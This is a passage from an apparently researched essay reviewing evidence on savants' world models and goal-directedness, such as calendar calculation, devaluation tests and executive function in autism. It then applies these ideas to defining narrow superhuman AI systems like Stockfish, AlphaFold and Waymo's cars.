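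This mixture also occurs in people without autism. YV, a non-autistic man with postgraduate training in mathematics, can name up to 93 weekdays in a minute and has published his method, which takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, scanned his brain while he judged whether statements about dates were true. He was right on 97% of dates from nearby decades and 77% of those from remote ones, such as the late eighteenth century. Different brain regions acted as hubs for nearby and remote dates, and areas towards the front of the brain were more prominent for remote ones. They conclude that memory replaces effortful calculation as material becomes familiar.

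If so, the skill can involve both memory and calculation. A person who has worked out the same dates hundreds of times will remember many of the answers, so quick recall of familiar dates doesn't show that the person doesn't know the rules.

### Reversed questions

FC is a French autistic man who was in his twenties when researchers tested him. His overall IQ was 68, but he scored at the 95th percentile on Raven's visual puzzles. Bouvet and colleagues, in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (2014), asked him for the weekdays of ten past and ten future dates, and he made one mistake in each set. Then they reversed the questions, asking for example which months of 2007 had a Monday the 5th. Ten such questions had 20 correct answers in total, and FC gave 16, with one wrong answer and three omissions.

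In 2007, the 5th fell on a Monday in February, March and November, which form one of the matching groups. Someone who knows the groups needs to find only one of these months to infer the other two. But FC could have reached the same answer by checking all twelve months, so his accuracy alone doesn't prove that he used the pattern.

An article in the education magazine Tes, *it will happen 32nd month*, describes the psychologist Richard Cowan's study of a Princeton mathematics professor who had devised a method of calendar calculation as a teenager. The professor was faster than all but one of six savants on twentieth-century dates, and faster than all of them on dates from 2079 to 2099. But he struggled to name years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, while the abler savants easily gave long lists of them in order.

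The professor found reversed questions difficult even though he certainly understood the calendar, so this difficulty can't show that someone has no model of it. It reflected the form of his knowledge, because his method ran from date to weekday and to go the other way he had to try one year after another. The savants seem to have linked dates and weekdays in both directions. Mottron and colleagues (2006), in *Non-algorithmic access to calendar information*, support a similar view of DBC, an autistic calculator who could also answer reversed questions. His errors were scattered at random across the year, and he made different ones when retested a year later. A fixed procedure that goes wrong at a particular step would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

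### Errors, priming and what savants remember

L.E., an autistic 18-year-old with severe difficulties on every other kind of test, did make errors that followed the calendar. Iavarone and colleagues (2007), in *Error Pattern in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, found that most of his wrong answers were the weekday before or after the right one. Random wrong answers would fall on those days only a third of the time. He was also slower and less accurate with dates further from the present. L.E. could explain little about how calendars work, so the researchers propose that he calculated the answers unconsciously. RN's errors look more like gaps in a list, since he was right on 58% of dates in May, June and July and on 85% in the other months.

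Another approach is priming, in which one question makes the next easier. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that calendar savants name the weekday of 1 November faster just after a question about 1 March than after one about 1 September. In any year, March and November start on the same weekday, so this suggests that savants link months that match. However, the March and November questions also have the same answer, so some of the gain might come from repeating a word.

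Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012), in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, avoided that difficulty by testing memory. Eight savants, five diagnosed with autism, read lists of dates or years, talked to the researcher for a minute and then recalled as many items as they could. In some lists, the items had a hidden link. The lists of full dates left out the weekdays, and in the first experiment the researchers asked the savants not to calculate them.

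| Hidden link | Items in list | Average recalled, linked list | Average recalled, control lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weekday | 8 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| All leap years | 10 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Dates 28 years apart | 8 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Easter Sundays, link not mentioned | 8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Easter Sundays, link mentioned | 8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

The 28-year result is the most informative. The control lists had dates 11 or 17 years apart, chosen so that they also shared weekdays within each half of the list, so working out the weekdays would have helped equally with every list. The savants must have been sensitive to the 28-year cycle itself, yet most couldn't say what linked the dates. Heavey and colleagues compare this to grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state the rules.

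The experiments had no comparison group, because people without the skill remember dates so poorly that they would have scored close to zero. Two of the eight, who often announced the links aloud, may also have contributed disproportionately to the averages, although Heavey and colleagues report that the pattern held for the group as a whole.

The advantage was again limited to the calendar, since the same savants recalled words linked by meaning or grammar no better than unrelated words. Earlier, Heavey (1997) found that savants remembered dates better after calculating them than after only studying them, as we would expect if they remember new dates by connecting them to a structure already in memory.

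### Musical savants

Music has regularities that a listener can learn, though they don't fully determine what comes next. Most Western music is tonal, meaning it is organised around a home note, and some notes and chords are much more likely than others to follow what came before. Atonal music avoids a home note, so expectations learned from tonal music are little help in predicting it.

In 1985 John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor studied a savant with an exceptional musical memory. He recalled tonal music better than atonal music, which Heavey and colleagues take as a sign that his knowledge followed the rules of tonal music. Unlike a tape recorder, a person who remembers music partly by expecting what comes next will do worse when those expectations fail, just as chess players remember real positions better than random ones. The result could also reflect familiarity, since anyone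 who grows up with Western music hears far more tonal pieces, but familiarity with a style is also how a listener would come to model it.

Improvisation comes closer to testing how a musician handles new cases, because the player has to produce music nobody has played before. Leslie Lemke's improvisations, which researchers judged comparable to a professional's, are hard to explain if he had only memorized music he had heard.

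Absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, requires no model. It amounts to a list of twelve sounds with their names. FC named 60 out of 60 notes correctly. He could also play songs on an organ straight after hearing them on the radio, and he composed a melody built mostly from thirds, a pleasant-sounding interval. The melody suggests some grasp of how notes go together, but a single tune that he played over and over is weak evidence.

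### Where the knowledge comes from

Rote memory explains part of the skill and may explain most of RN's. It can't explain DG's work with unnamed years or the 28-year effect in Heavey's experiment. A person might begin by memorising dates and later pick up the calendar's regularities without noticing. Heavey and colleagues favour this view. They think attention to detail draws autistic people to individual dates, and the links between dates form with experience. Neural networks can similarly learn regularities from examples.

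Practice must matter too, and ordinary people can learn the basics quickly. Hughes and colleagues gave 13 autistic savants, 10 other autistic adults and 35 non-autistic adults tutorials that took only about 35 minutes. The tutorials covered the year 2015, including the rule of matching months. All three groups had done equally well on a test of mental addition.

In the final test of 40 dates, the non-autistic group got about 77% right, the savants 74% and the other autistic adults 58%, but the differences were not statistically reliable. The savants were reliably slower. When the previous question gave no help, they took 17.8 seconds on average, against about 12 seconds in each of the other groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which fits the idea that savants' skills grow out of unusually persistent practice.

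They also treat the result as evidence against Mottron's proposal that savant skills come from veridical mapping, the ability to match corresponding structures. Mottron, Bouvet and colleagues (2013), in *Veridical mapping in the development of exceptional autistic abilities*, argue that the skills develop as a person links the matching parts of such structures. Once two parts are linked, the person can recall either one from the other, which would explain why savants find reversed questions easy. Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon (2021), in *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language*, add that savants grasp the laws of the calendar implicitly after seeing only a few calendars.

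FC illustrates the theory best. He told Bouvet and colleagues that he thinks of dates as musical notes, with C as Monday, D as Tuesday and so on up to B as Sunday, and the next C as the following Monday. He also matched the twelve keys of the octave to the twelve months. In 168 trials, he always judged correctly whether a note and a weekday matched. He does sums by a similar conversion. To add 1,728 and 2,932, he turns them into minutes and seconds, adds the times and turns the result back into 4,660.

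This system is practical for dates because the white keys repeat every seven notes, so a keyboard can be used to count weekdays. To get from 8 January 2015 to 8 November, FC could start at F for Thursday and go up three white keys to B for Sunday. But he would still need to know that the weekday shifts by three between those months, so the mapping explains how he might keep track of a calculation better than it explains how he learned the calendar.

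The evidence doesn't settle whether the theory is right. Bouvet's team, which included Mottron, showed that FC's associations were stable, but not that he needs them to answer questions about dates. The theory is mainly about people who discover the rules for themselves, but Hughes and colleagues taught their participants the rules. They also relied on savants' own reports of their skills, and 13 people are too few to rule out a modest advantage. Their experiment does count against the stronger idea that savants learn any rule-based system faster than other people.

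In 1999 the Australian scientist Allan Snyder and John Mitchell proposed instead that savant skills are latent in everyone, as Discover's *The Inner Savant* reports. In their view, most people are aware only of the meaningful patterns their brains construct, while savants can access the raw information underneath. Snyder later tried to bring out such skills in ordinary volunteers by using magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the left temporal lobe. He reported that some of them improved at tasks such as estimating the number of dots on a screen. The groups were small, and no large independent study has yet replicated the effect, so these experiments add little support for now.

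Even if the effect is real, it would explain skill at drawing or estimating numbers better than skill with calendars. Nothing in the appearance of "8 November 2015" indicates a Sunday. The seven-day week and the leap-year rule are human conventions that people have to learn. The memory experiments also fit poorly with Snyder's explanation, because a person with direct access to raw information should remember atonal music just as well as tonal music, and dates 17 years apart just as well as dates 28 years apart.

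### From the calendar to the wider world

Some savants, then, have a model of their field. DG had a model of the year, and other savants have one that lets them recall dates by a 28-year cycle they can't describe. These models vary greatly in how far they extend, and RN's case shows that fluent answers can come from something much closer to a list.

None of these experiments measured how well savants model the wider world. The calendar is unusually easy to model because forty numbers and a few rules are enough for a century, and nothing anyone does can change what day it is. A person can master it whether they know nothing or plenty about weather, money or other people.

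The Easter lists suggest that savants' knowledge of events may be separate from their knowledge of the calendar's structure. The date of Easter depends on the moon, so it doesn't follow from the pattern of weekdays and leap years. The savants knew many past Easters, but the Easter link helped their recall only after the researcher had pointed it out. That list also always came last, so practice may have helped too. The result is some evidence of how savants organise dates, but it shows very little about how well they understand the events.

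FC's intelligence test comes a little closer. On Wechsler subtests, where the average score is 10, he scored 1 for general knowledge, 4 for questions about everyday situations and 2 for arranging pictures into a story. Arranging the pictures does involve working out what follows from what. But FC has limited speech and trouble with rapid instructions, and his score on Raven's puzzles was excellent, so the low scores may partly reflect how the examiner put the questions.

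Some evidence also suggests that FC is interested in how other people feel and has found his own way to ask. In his system, January is very, very bad and June is very, very good, and he asks his parents which month their happiness is like. DG, whose IQ was 52, could say what he had done on 15 of 25 dates for which his father had kept receipts, some of them years old. Neither observation measures a world model, but both show that a person with a low score and a narrow skill can have other interests and abilities. A calendar calculator can work out that 25 December 2028 will be a Monday, but to learn about the person's broader world model, an experimenter would have to ask whether the post office will be open that day, and why.

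## Goal-directedness: what experiments with autistic people and savants show

With a world model, a person can predict what an action will lead to. Goal-directedness concerns what the person then does about it. The word covers at least four things, which a young pianist can illustrate:

- *Sensitivity to outcomes.* A pianist who plays scales to earn sweets plays fewer of them after eating too many sweets.
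- *Executive control.* The pianist works out which passages to learn first, notices a wrong note and drops a fingering that doesn't work.
- *Drive.* The pianist practises for hours every day and would rather do that than anything else.
- *Managing a life.* The pianist gets to the concert on time, pays the rent, and looks for other work after injuring a hand.

These kinds of goal-directedness needn't go together. Someone may practise for eight hours a day and forget to pay every bill, and a small child can lose interest in sweets after eating enough of them, long before the child can plan a week. Managing a life comes closest to the kind of agency debated in AI, but most of the experiments measure sensitivity to outcomes or executive control, which are much easier to test in an hour.

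### How the devaluation test works

In experimental psychology, an action is goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value. A habit is an action that a situation triggers whether or not the person or animal still wants the result. Either can look purposeful, as when a rat presses a lever and eats the food pellet that drops out.

Adams and Dickinson devised a test in the early 1980s to separate them. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

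1. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less attractive. They let the rat eat its fill, or give it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. No pellets arrive, however often it does so.

The test withholds the pellets because otherwise the rat could taste one, find it unpleasant and learn on the spot to press less. Without them, to press less it has to remember what the lever used to produce and recognise that it no longer wants that. Goal-directed action in this sense therefore requires a very small world model, in which the lever leads to the pellet. After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, but after long training they keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

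Experimenters can often just tell people that a reward has lost its value. In a task from *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, participants swipe one way for gold coins and the other way for silver ones, and then learn that the piggy bank for one kind of coin is full. Someone swiping for the money should then lose interest in that kind of coin.

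The test is not demanding, since children over two usually pass versions of it. Younger children show no effect or only a brief one.

### Three experiments on autism

Repetitive behaviour is part of the diagnosis of autism, so researchers have wondered whether autistic people rely on habit more than others do. Three experiments gave conflicting results, and none was a study of savants.

In *Goal-directed action control in children with autism spectrum disorders* (2014), Geurts and de Wit compared 24 autistic children aged 8 to 12 with 24 other children of similar age and the same sex. In their slips-of-action test, a child first learns how to respond to each of several pictures to win something. Some of the winnings then become worthless, and the child has to respond only to the pictures that still lead to something valuable. As *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* explains, a person with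 strong habits should respond more often to pictures that lead to worthless winnings. The autistic children learned the responses as well as the others and were no worse at ignoring those pictures. With only 24 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

An experiment with young adults, published in 2016, found the opposite. Participants learned to press keys for two kinds of food and then ate one kind until they were full. The comparison group then pressed less for that food, but the autistic group did not, although they rated it as less pleasant than before. People with social anxiety disorder responded the same way as the autistic group, so the insensitivity was not specific to autism. Anxiety is common among autistic people and might account for some of it.

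In *Reward Devaluation in Autistic Children and Adolescents with Complex Needs*, Lambrechts, Cook and colleagues (2020) studied people whom researchers usually leave out. Their 27 participants, aged 4 to 15, went to special schools and could not manage daily tasks independently. Ten spoke little or not at all. Only four did well enough on a vocabulary test to receive a standard score.

Each child saw two pictures on a touchscreen, such as a red flower and a yellow flower. Touching one started a four-second clip from one cartoon, and touching the other started a clip from a different cartoon. After 16 choices, the researchers played one clip ten times in a row to make it less appealing. The child then made 16 more choices, but no clips followed. In other rounds the reward was a few seconds of music or, for nearly all the children, a sticker. The researchers first tried the video version on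 five-year-olds without a diagnosis.

| Group and reward | Children analysed | Average fall in choices of the repeated reward (percentage points) | Children with a clear fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds, video | 18 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Autistic participants, video | 17 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Autistic participants, music | 14 | 11.2 | 7 |
| Autistic participants, stickers | 13 | 9.6 | 7 |

The autistic children's falls for video and music were statistically reliable and about as large as the five-year-olds', although Lambrechts and colleagues had predicted no lasting effect. Their fall for stickers was as large as the one for video but not statistically reliable, which is only weak evidence that stickers worked differently. The researchers suspect that the two kinds of sticker were too alike and that children enjoyed setting off the machine that dispensed them.

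The final column doesn't show that half the children lacked goal-directed control, or that any particular child had it. With 16 choices, a "clear fall" meant choosing the repeated reward at least two fewer times than before. A child who touched the pictures at random would do that about 30% of the time, and a child with a mild preference would often fail to.

The experiment may have made the group look more goal-directed than it was, because the researchers excluded children who almost always touched the same picture or the same side, or who strictly alternated. This removed two children for video, three for music and five for stickers. Their choices were unusable, but they were also the children most likely to be acting out of habit.

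The other feature is how the clip lost its value. In rat experiments, the outcome loses its value away from the lever. Here, the child touched the picture to start the ten repeats, and might have learned only that this picture now led to something tedious. That is still learning from outcomes, but it requires less than working out that an action learned earlier leads to an outcome the child no longer wants.

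### What a failed test means

Rats become less sensitive to outcomes with practice. If the human tests measure habit, people should too. De Wit and colleagues tried to show this five times and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, after either 6 or 99 practice trials. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist. Of the other four attempts, one used a loud noise, one used a slips-of-action task, and two repeated a snack experiment that had apparently worked in 2009.

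This makes a poor score harder to interpret. It might reflect strong habits or weak goal-directed control, and the tests can't separate the two.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, doubt that a poor score necessarily shows habit. People in a snack experiment know that nobody will make them eat what they win. Someone who is full may keep pressing for snacks because they want to take the food home, or because pressing is less boring than sitting still. The researcher would record this as habit, even though it is goal-directed behaviour.

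To avoid this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues paid 107 students for pressing keys over one or three days, then changed one of the outcomes from a gain to a loss. Most students responded as people pursuing money would, however long they had trained. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the change. The team also reanalysed data from two earlier snack experiments and again found that people tended to persist when the food had lost less of its appeal.

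The 2016 experiment on autism used food in this way. Its participants rated the food as less pleasant on average, but some of them may still have wanted it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also point out that some people stop eating before they are full because they fear being judged. People with social anxiety seem especially likely to do this. Nobody has checked whether this fear explains the 2016 result, but it is at least as plausible an explanation as a general inability to act on goals.

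The evidence for such an inability in autism is therefore weak. Geurts and de Wit found no sign of it, and Lambrechts and colleagues found some goal-directed choice even among children with very limited language. Neither result proves that autistic people are as goal-directed as anyone else, but a single experiment with snacks is not strong enough evidence to use autism as an example of skill without goals.

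### Control inside the field of skill

Executive function covers planning, monitoring, inhibition and switching. Psychologists first used the term for what patients lose after frontal lobe damage. Autistic people often have difficulty with tests of executive function. *Talent in autism* argues that a theory of autism based on these difficulties does not easily explain why some autistic people have special talents.

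Savant artists' drawings give mixed evidence about how much the artists plan. Many of these artists rarely rub anything out, which could mean that they plan well or that they don't check for mistakes. Nadia began anywhere on the page and often ran off the edge, which doesn't suggest much planning.

*Executive functions in savant artists with autism* (Crane, Pring and colleagues, 2011) reported the first direct test. It compared nine savant artists with nine autistic adults without the talent and nine non-autistic adults, nearly all with learning difficulties. These were apparently the same matched groups that took the block design test.

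The first task was to invent as many abstract patterns as possible in four minutes. Participants were not allowed to draw real objects, scribble or repeat themselves. In a second four-minute round, every pattern also had to have exactly four lines. The researchers counted the patterns and calculated the share that were repeats or close variations and the share that followed the rules.

The other task, card sorting, involved no drawing. The participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is correct, and the experimenter says only whether each choice is right. After six correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. A person who has trouble switching keeps using the old rule.

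| Average result | Savant artists | Autistic adults without the talent | Non-autistic comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns drawn | 29.4 | 12.3 | 27.6 |
| Repeats and close variations | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| Patterns that kept to the rules | 57% | 38% | 57% |
| Card-sorting categories completed, out of 6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Card-sorting errors, out of 48 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 17.4 |

The savants drew more than twice as many patterns as the other autistic adults (t = 3.23, which would rarely arise by chance). They repeated themselves just as often, and the three groups did not differ in card sorting. Crane and colleagues conclude that the savants' talent protects some executive abilities, but only within their field.

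The difference in the number of patterns is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With nine people in each group, the figures are compatible with a true gap of about 6 to 28 patterns. The savants also did no better than the adults with learning difficulties. The savants' control was normal for their IQ, while the other autistic adults had less control than is normal for theirs.

The evidence that the savants followed the rules better is weaker than Crane and colleagues suggest. They report the difference between 57% and 38% as statistically significant, with t = 2.07. But with groups of this size, t has to reach 2.12 for significance unless the researchers predicted which group would do better, and they had made no prediction about the savants.

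The least secure claim is that the savants' advantage is limited to their field. They also did slightly better than the other autistic adults at card sorting, and nine people per group are far too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Card sorting also didn't distinguish autistic from non-autistic adults, although it often does in other studies, so it may have been a poor measure for people with these IQs. Crane and colleagues call for a wider range of tasks.

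Another experiment, apparently with the same nine artists, suggests that savants' advantages aren't neatly confined to drawing. In *Creativity in savant artists with autism*, participants turned squiggles and pairs of lines into pictures. The savants' pictures were no more original than those of the other autistic adults, though they added more detail in one of the two tests. Participants also combined ready-made shapes, such as a semicircle and a letter J, into recognisable objects, such as an umbrella. This task required no drawing, yet the savants' ideas were more original than those of the other autistic adults and about as original as those of talented art students.

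Even if the savants do have better control when they draw, there are several possible explanations. They might be better at planning and checking their drawings, which would be a form of goal-directedness limited to drawing. Or drawing might be so easy for them that they have attention to spare for the rules. They might also just be quick with a pen. Crane and colleagues favour something close to this last explanation, in which savants are good at using what they see to guide their hands. That would explain why the savants produced more patterns without repeating themselves any less, since avoiding repetition depends on remembering what is already on the page. Testing art students on the same task would have shown how much of the advantage comes from drawing for ten hours a week.

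### Why savants practise

Ten hours a week is a lot of drawing for someone with no job or exam that requires it. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested in 2009 that autism leaves more time and mental capacity for practice. Most people use much of both to keep track of what others think and feel. A person who is less interested in that can use them to practice the piano or calendar calculation.

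Julia Simner and colleagues proposed in the same year that savants practise because they are obsessive. On this view, their urge to rehearse matters more than any time they gain by socialising less.

In their first experiment, Hughes and colleagues compared these explanations by giving online questionnaires to 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them and 31 non-autistic adults. They reasoned that savants should have poorer social and communication skills than other autistic people if Happé and Vital are right, and should be more obsessive if Simner is right.

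The savants scored higher than the other autistic adults on systemising, the drive to find rules. They also reported more sensory sensitivity and stronger technical and spatial interests. On the obsessions questionnaire, they scored higher on the scale for worries and getting things "just right", but the groups did not reliably differ on the scales for contamination, doubts or checking. The savants did not differ from the other autistic adults in social or communication skills. Hughes and colleagues conclude that obsession explains the practice better than freed resources do.

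The answers don't fully support that conclusion. The "just right" scale covers things like taking a long time to get dressed, worrying about bumping into people and believing in unlucky numbers. Someone who does these things might also play a passage fifty times until it is perfect, but the questionnaire had no questions about practice.

The researchers chose autistic people who could give consent independently, and classed them as savants if they said they had a skill beyond the abilities of the general population. Nobody tested the skills. As a check, Hughes and colleagues note that people who reported more skills also scored higher for technical and spatial interests. But the participants reported both themselves, so the correlation can't show that the skills were real. Because everyone in the sample could consent independently, the results also can't tell us much about someone like Kim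 Peek, who needed help every day.

Members of the team had proposed the two theories that the results supported best, Simner's and the hyper-systemising theory. This is a good reason for another group to try to replicate the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The test of Happé and Vital's theory has a different problem. Hughes and colleagues found that savants have the same social difficulties as other autistic people, but the theory could still be true if reduced interest in other people frees up time for all autistic people and only some use it to develop a skill. Hughes and colleagues allow that something like a preference for solitary activities might still play a part. Daniel and Menashe note that autistic people with special abilities tend to have better social skills than those without, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory. But those with special abilities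 also tend to have higher IQs, which may explain some of the difference.

For *Is Talent in Autism Spectrum Disorders Associated with a Specific Cognitive and Behavioural Phenotype?*, Bennett and Heaton (2012) asked the parents of 125 autistic children and young people about special skills. Parents of the 52 with a skill were more likely than the other parents to say that their child became absorbed in topics of interest, but no more likely to describe the child as rigid, obsessional or ritualistic. About 65% of them said that the child spent a lot of time on the skill, and 78% that the child had no formal training in it.

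Bennett and Heaton then examined three boys with exceptional skills in drumming, mathematics and drawing. None showed unusual repetitive behaviour during a standard assessment for autism. In a set of memory tests, each boy's best result was on a measure of attention and concentration, although the artist's score was only average for his age.

A later comparison of 17 autistic boys with verified skills and 19 without gave similar results. Parents in both groups reported about the same number of obsessions, but the skilled boys scored much higher for attention and concentration. That measure consists largely of repeating numbers and putting items in order, and ten of the 17 were skilled at mathematics. It is weak evidence about whether a child will return to the same activity day after day for years.

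Parents and savants disagree about obsession, but both could be right, because the parents were describing children and the savants were adults. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome* reports that Howlin's team had earlier found no particular link between special skills and repetitive behaviour, but Hughes and colleagues point out that the team's questionnaire had only five questions. The evidence is better for absorption in a topic than for obsession in general, and nobody has shown that either one causes the practice.

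Whether savants practise out of compulsion or absorption matters for goal-directedness. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that had lost their value. If savants practise for a similar reason, they might continue even when they no longer want what the practice brings. A person absorbed in drawing, by contrast, may draw all day because they enjoy it, in which case they are pursuing a goal even if it looks like a habit. Lambrechts and colleagues also raise the possibility that repetitive behaviour in autism is rewarding in itself.

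A devaluation test could help here if researchers first found out what the person gets from the activity. A pianist who plays for applause should play less in an empty room, but one who plays for love of the sound may play just as much. None of these questionnaires can distinguish between these two pianists, or between either of them and someone who feels unable to stop.

### Managing a whole life

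There is much less evidence about how savants run their lives. The Scientific American blog post *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* reports that developing a savant skill almost never impairs language, social skills or daily living. But a quarter of the parents in Bennett and Heaton's survey thought that the time spent on the skill interfered with their child's development, while 53% disagreed.

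Both sources address whether the skill does harm, not how well the person copes. A savant might be unable to live alone for reasons unrelated to the skill. To find out whether people with extreme skill usually manage their lives poorly, researchers would have to compare savants with autistic people of similar age and IQ who have no such skill, on everyday tasks such as planning a journey and finding another route when the train doesn't come.

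They would also have to choose the savants regardless of how well the savants cope. Some definitions contrast the special skill with weak everyday abilities. A researcher who uses such a definition will find that savants cope poorly, because it excludes anyone who copes well.

How much someone depends on other people is also a poor guide to whether they have goals. A person may know what they want but be unable to ask for it, or know where they want to go but find the bus too noisy to take. The children Lambrechts and colleagues tested needed a lot of help with daily life, but some sang and danced along to the clips, and some were upset when the game ended.

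## What counts as a narrow superhuman system

A narrow superhuman system is an AI system that exceeds the best people in one field and has little competence outside it, such as the chess program Stockfish. No savant is that narrow, since even Kim Peek could talk with his father and recognise him across a room. To apply the definition, we need to know what makes a system narrow and which people it has to beat.

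### Three things "narrow" can mean

An AI system can be narrow in what it can do, in what its developers trained it to do, or in what people use it for. Stockfish is narrow in all three ways, since its programmers built it to play chess, it can do nothing else, and people use it only for that. Other systems may be narrow in only one or two. If a bus company instructs a general chatbot on its website to answer only questions about timetables, the chatbot's use is narrow, but it could still translate a poem if someone removed the instruction. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but biologists use its predictions in many kinds of research.

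*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, defines narrow AI partly by its training, as AI "trained for a specific task or family of tasks". Chess programs and AlphaFold fit this definition, but language models are hard to classify. Their developers first train them on a single task, predicting the next piece of a text. Doing this well takes many different abilities, so the models can also write programs and explain tax law. The essay avoids the problem by adding that a narrow system lacks general intelligence, which is a condition on what the system can do rather than on how it was trained.

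Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, regardless of how it works inside or whether anyone has put it to use. This is the best basis for asking whether skill can exist without goals or a world model, because restricting a system's use hides its other abilities without removing them. The bus company's product, for example, is a narrow use of a broad model. To find out what a system can do, an experimenter must first remove its instructions and filters.

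Morris and colleagues sort systems by breadth into only two groups, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that breadth comes in degrees and propose a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 system has mastered a single task, such as one game. A level 2 system has mastered a set of closely related tasks, such as board games, and a level 3 system works in several fields that need different abilities. Level 5 covers every kind of human mental work.

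Narrow superhuman systems belong at levels 1 and 2. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, used the same training method to reach a superhuman standard at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each finished player belongs at level 1 rather than level 2.

### Better than whom?

Morris and colleagues call a system superhuman if it outperforms everyone, and "exceptional" if it matches the top 1% of adults with the relevant skill. They class Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold as superhuman. Their exceptional systems include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go professionals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance. How Deep Blue is classified matters little, because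 today's chess programs are far stronger than any person. The standard matters more when a company has compared its system only with ordinary people.

Even a pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, so superhuman performance isn't remarkable in itself. Morris and colleagues don't count calculator software as AI. Playing chess and predicting protein structures are more interesting because no short recipe solves them.

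### Chess, proteins, driving and diagnosis

The table applies the three meanings of "narrow" to four systems. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system for diagnosing illness.

| System | What it can do | What its developers built it for | What people use it for | Better than the best people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Play chess | Chess | Playing and analysing chess | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Predict protein structures | Predicting protein structures | Many kinds of biology | Yes, at prediction |
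| Waymo's cars | Drive in the areas they serve | Driving | Carrying passengers | Not shown |
| MAI-DxO | Diagnose illness, and probably much else | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, in simulated cases | Not shown |

Game-playing programs behave somewhat like agents during a game, whatever they represent about the board. Stockfish is the clearest case. It chooses moves that lead towards a win and finds new ones when the opponent does something unexpected.

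AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of amino acids that a biologist enters. Unlike a chess engine, it has no opponent and makes no further moves after returning its answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* credits AlphaFold with better predictions than the most capable scientists can make, but the comparison with people is less direct than in chess because scientists usually find a structure by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, instead of predicting it.

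Waymo's driverless taxis are harder to classify. They are clearly narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a driverless car couldn't make a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its camera.

The evidence that driverless cars are superhuman is weaker than it looks. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault, over 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. Its figures to the end of June cover about 271 million miles and show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, about 3 where average drivers would have had about 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found a smaller but still large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against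 4.06 for human drivers.

These figures compare the cars with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they don't show that the cars drive better than the best drivers.

In November 2026 the cars also mishandled freeway situations that most drivers manage. On 5 November three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo had already reported more than a dozen similar intrusions into freeway work zones in June. On 11 November the state barred its cars from freeways. Waymo replied that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless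 cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

The crash figures and the failures are compatible. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, so the 82% may be a poor guide to freeways. A car that never gets drunk or bored can also have far fewer crashes than people do on average and still handle a rare situation badly, such as by misreading a row of traffic cones.

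Even so, the cars show that a narrow system can pursue a goal. They choose a route, avoid obstacles and change course when traffic changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems on four features of agents: breadth, how far the system can act without direction, how much it can affect the world, and how complex its goals are. A higher number means more of that feature.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Effect on the world | Complexity of goals |
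|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo's cars | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Waymo's cars rank below both chatbots on breadth but above them on autonomy and effect on the world. This makes them a plausible counterexample to the idea that a narrower system is always less of an agent. The ratings don't establish a general pattern, because they are two researchers' judgments of four systems, and much more capable models have since replaced both chatbots.

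Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat breadth as one of the four components of agency. By that definition, a narrow system is less of an agent no matter what it does in its own field. Testing whether breadth and agency go together therefore requires a definition of agency that excludes breadth, because otherwise the two would be linked partly by definition.

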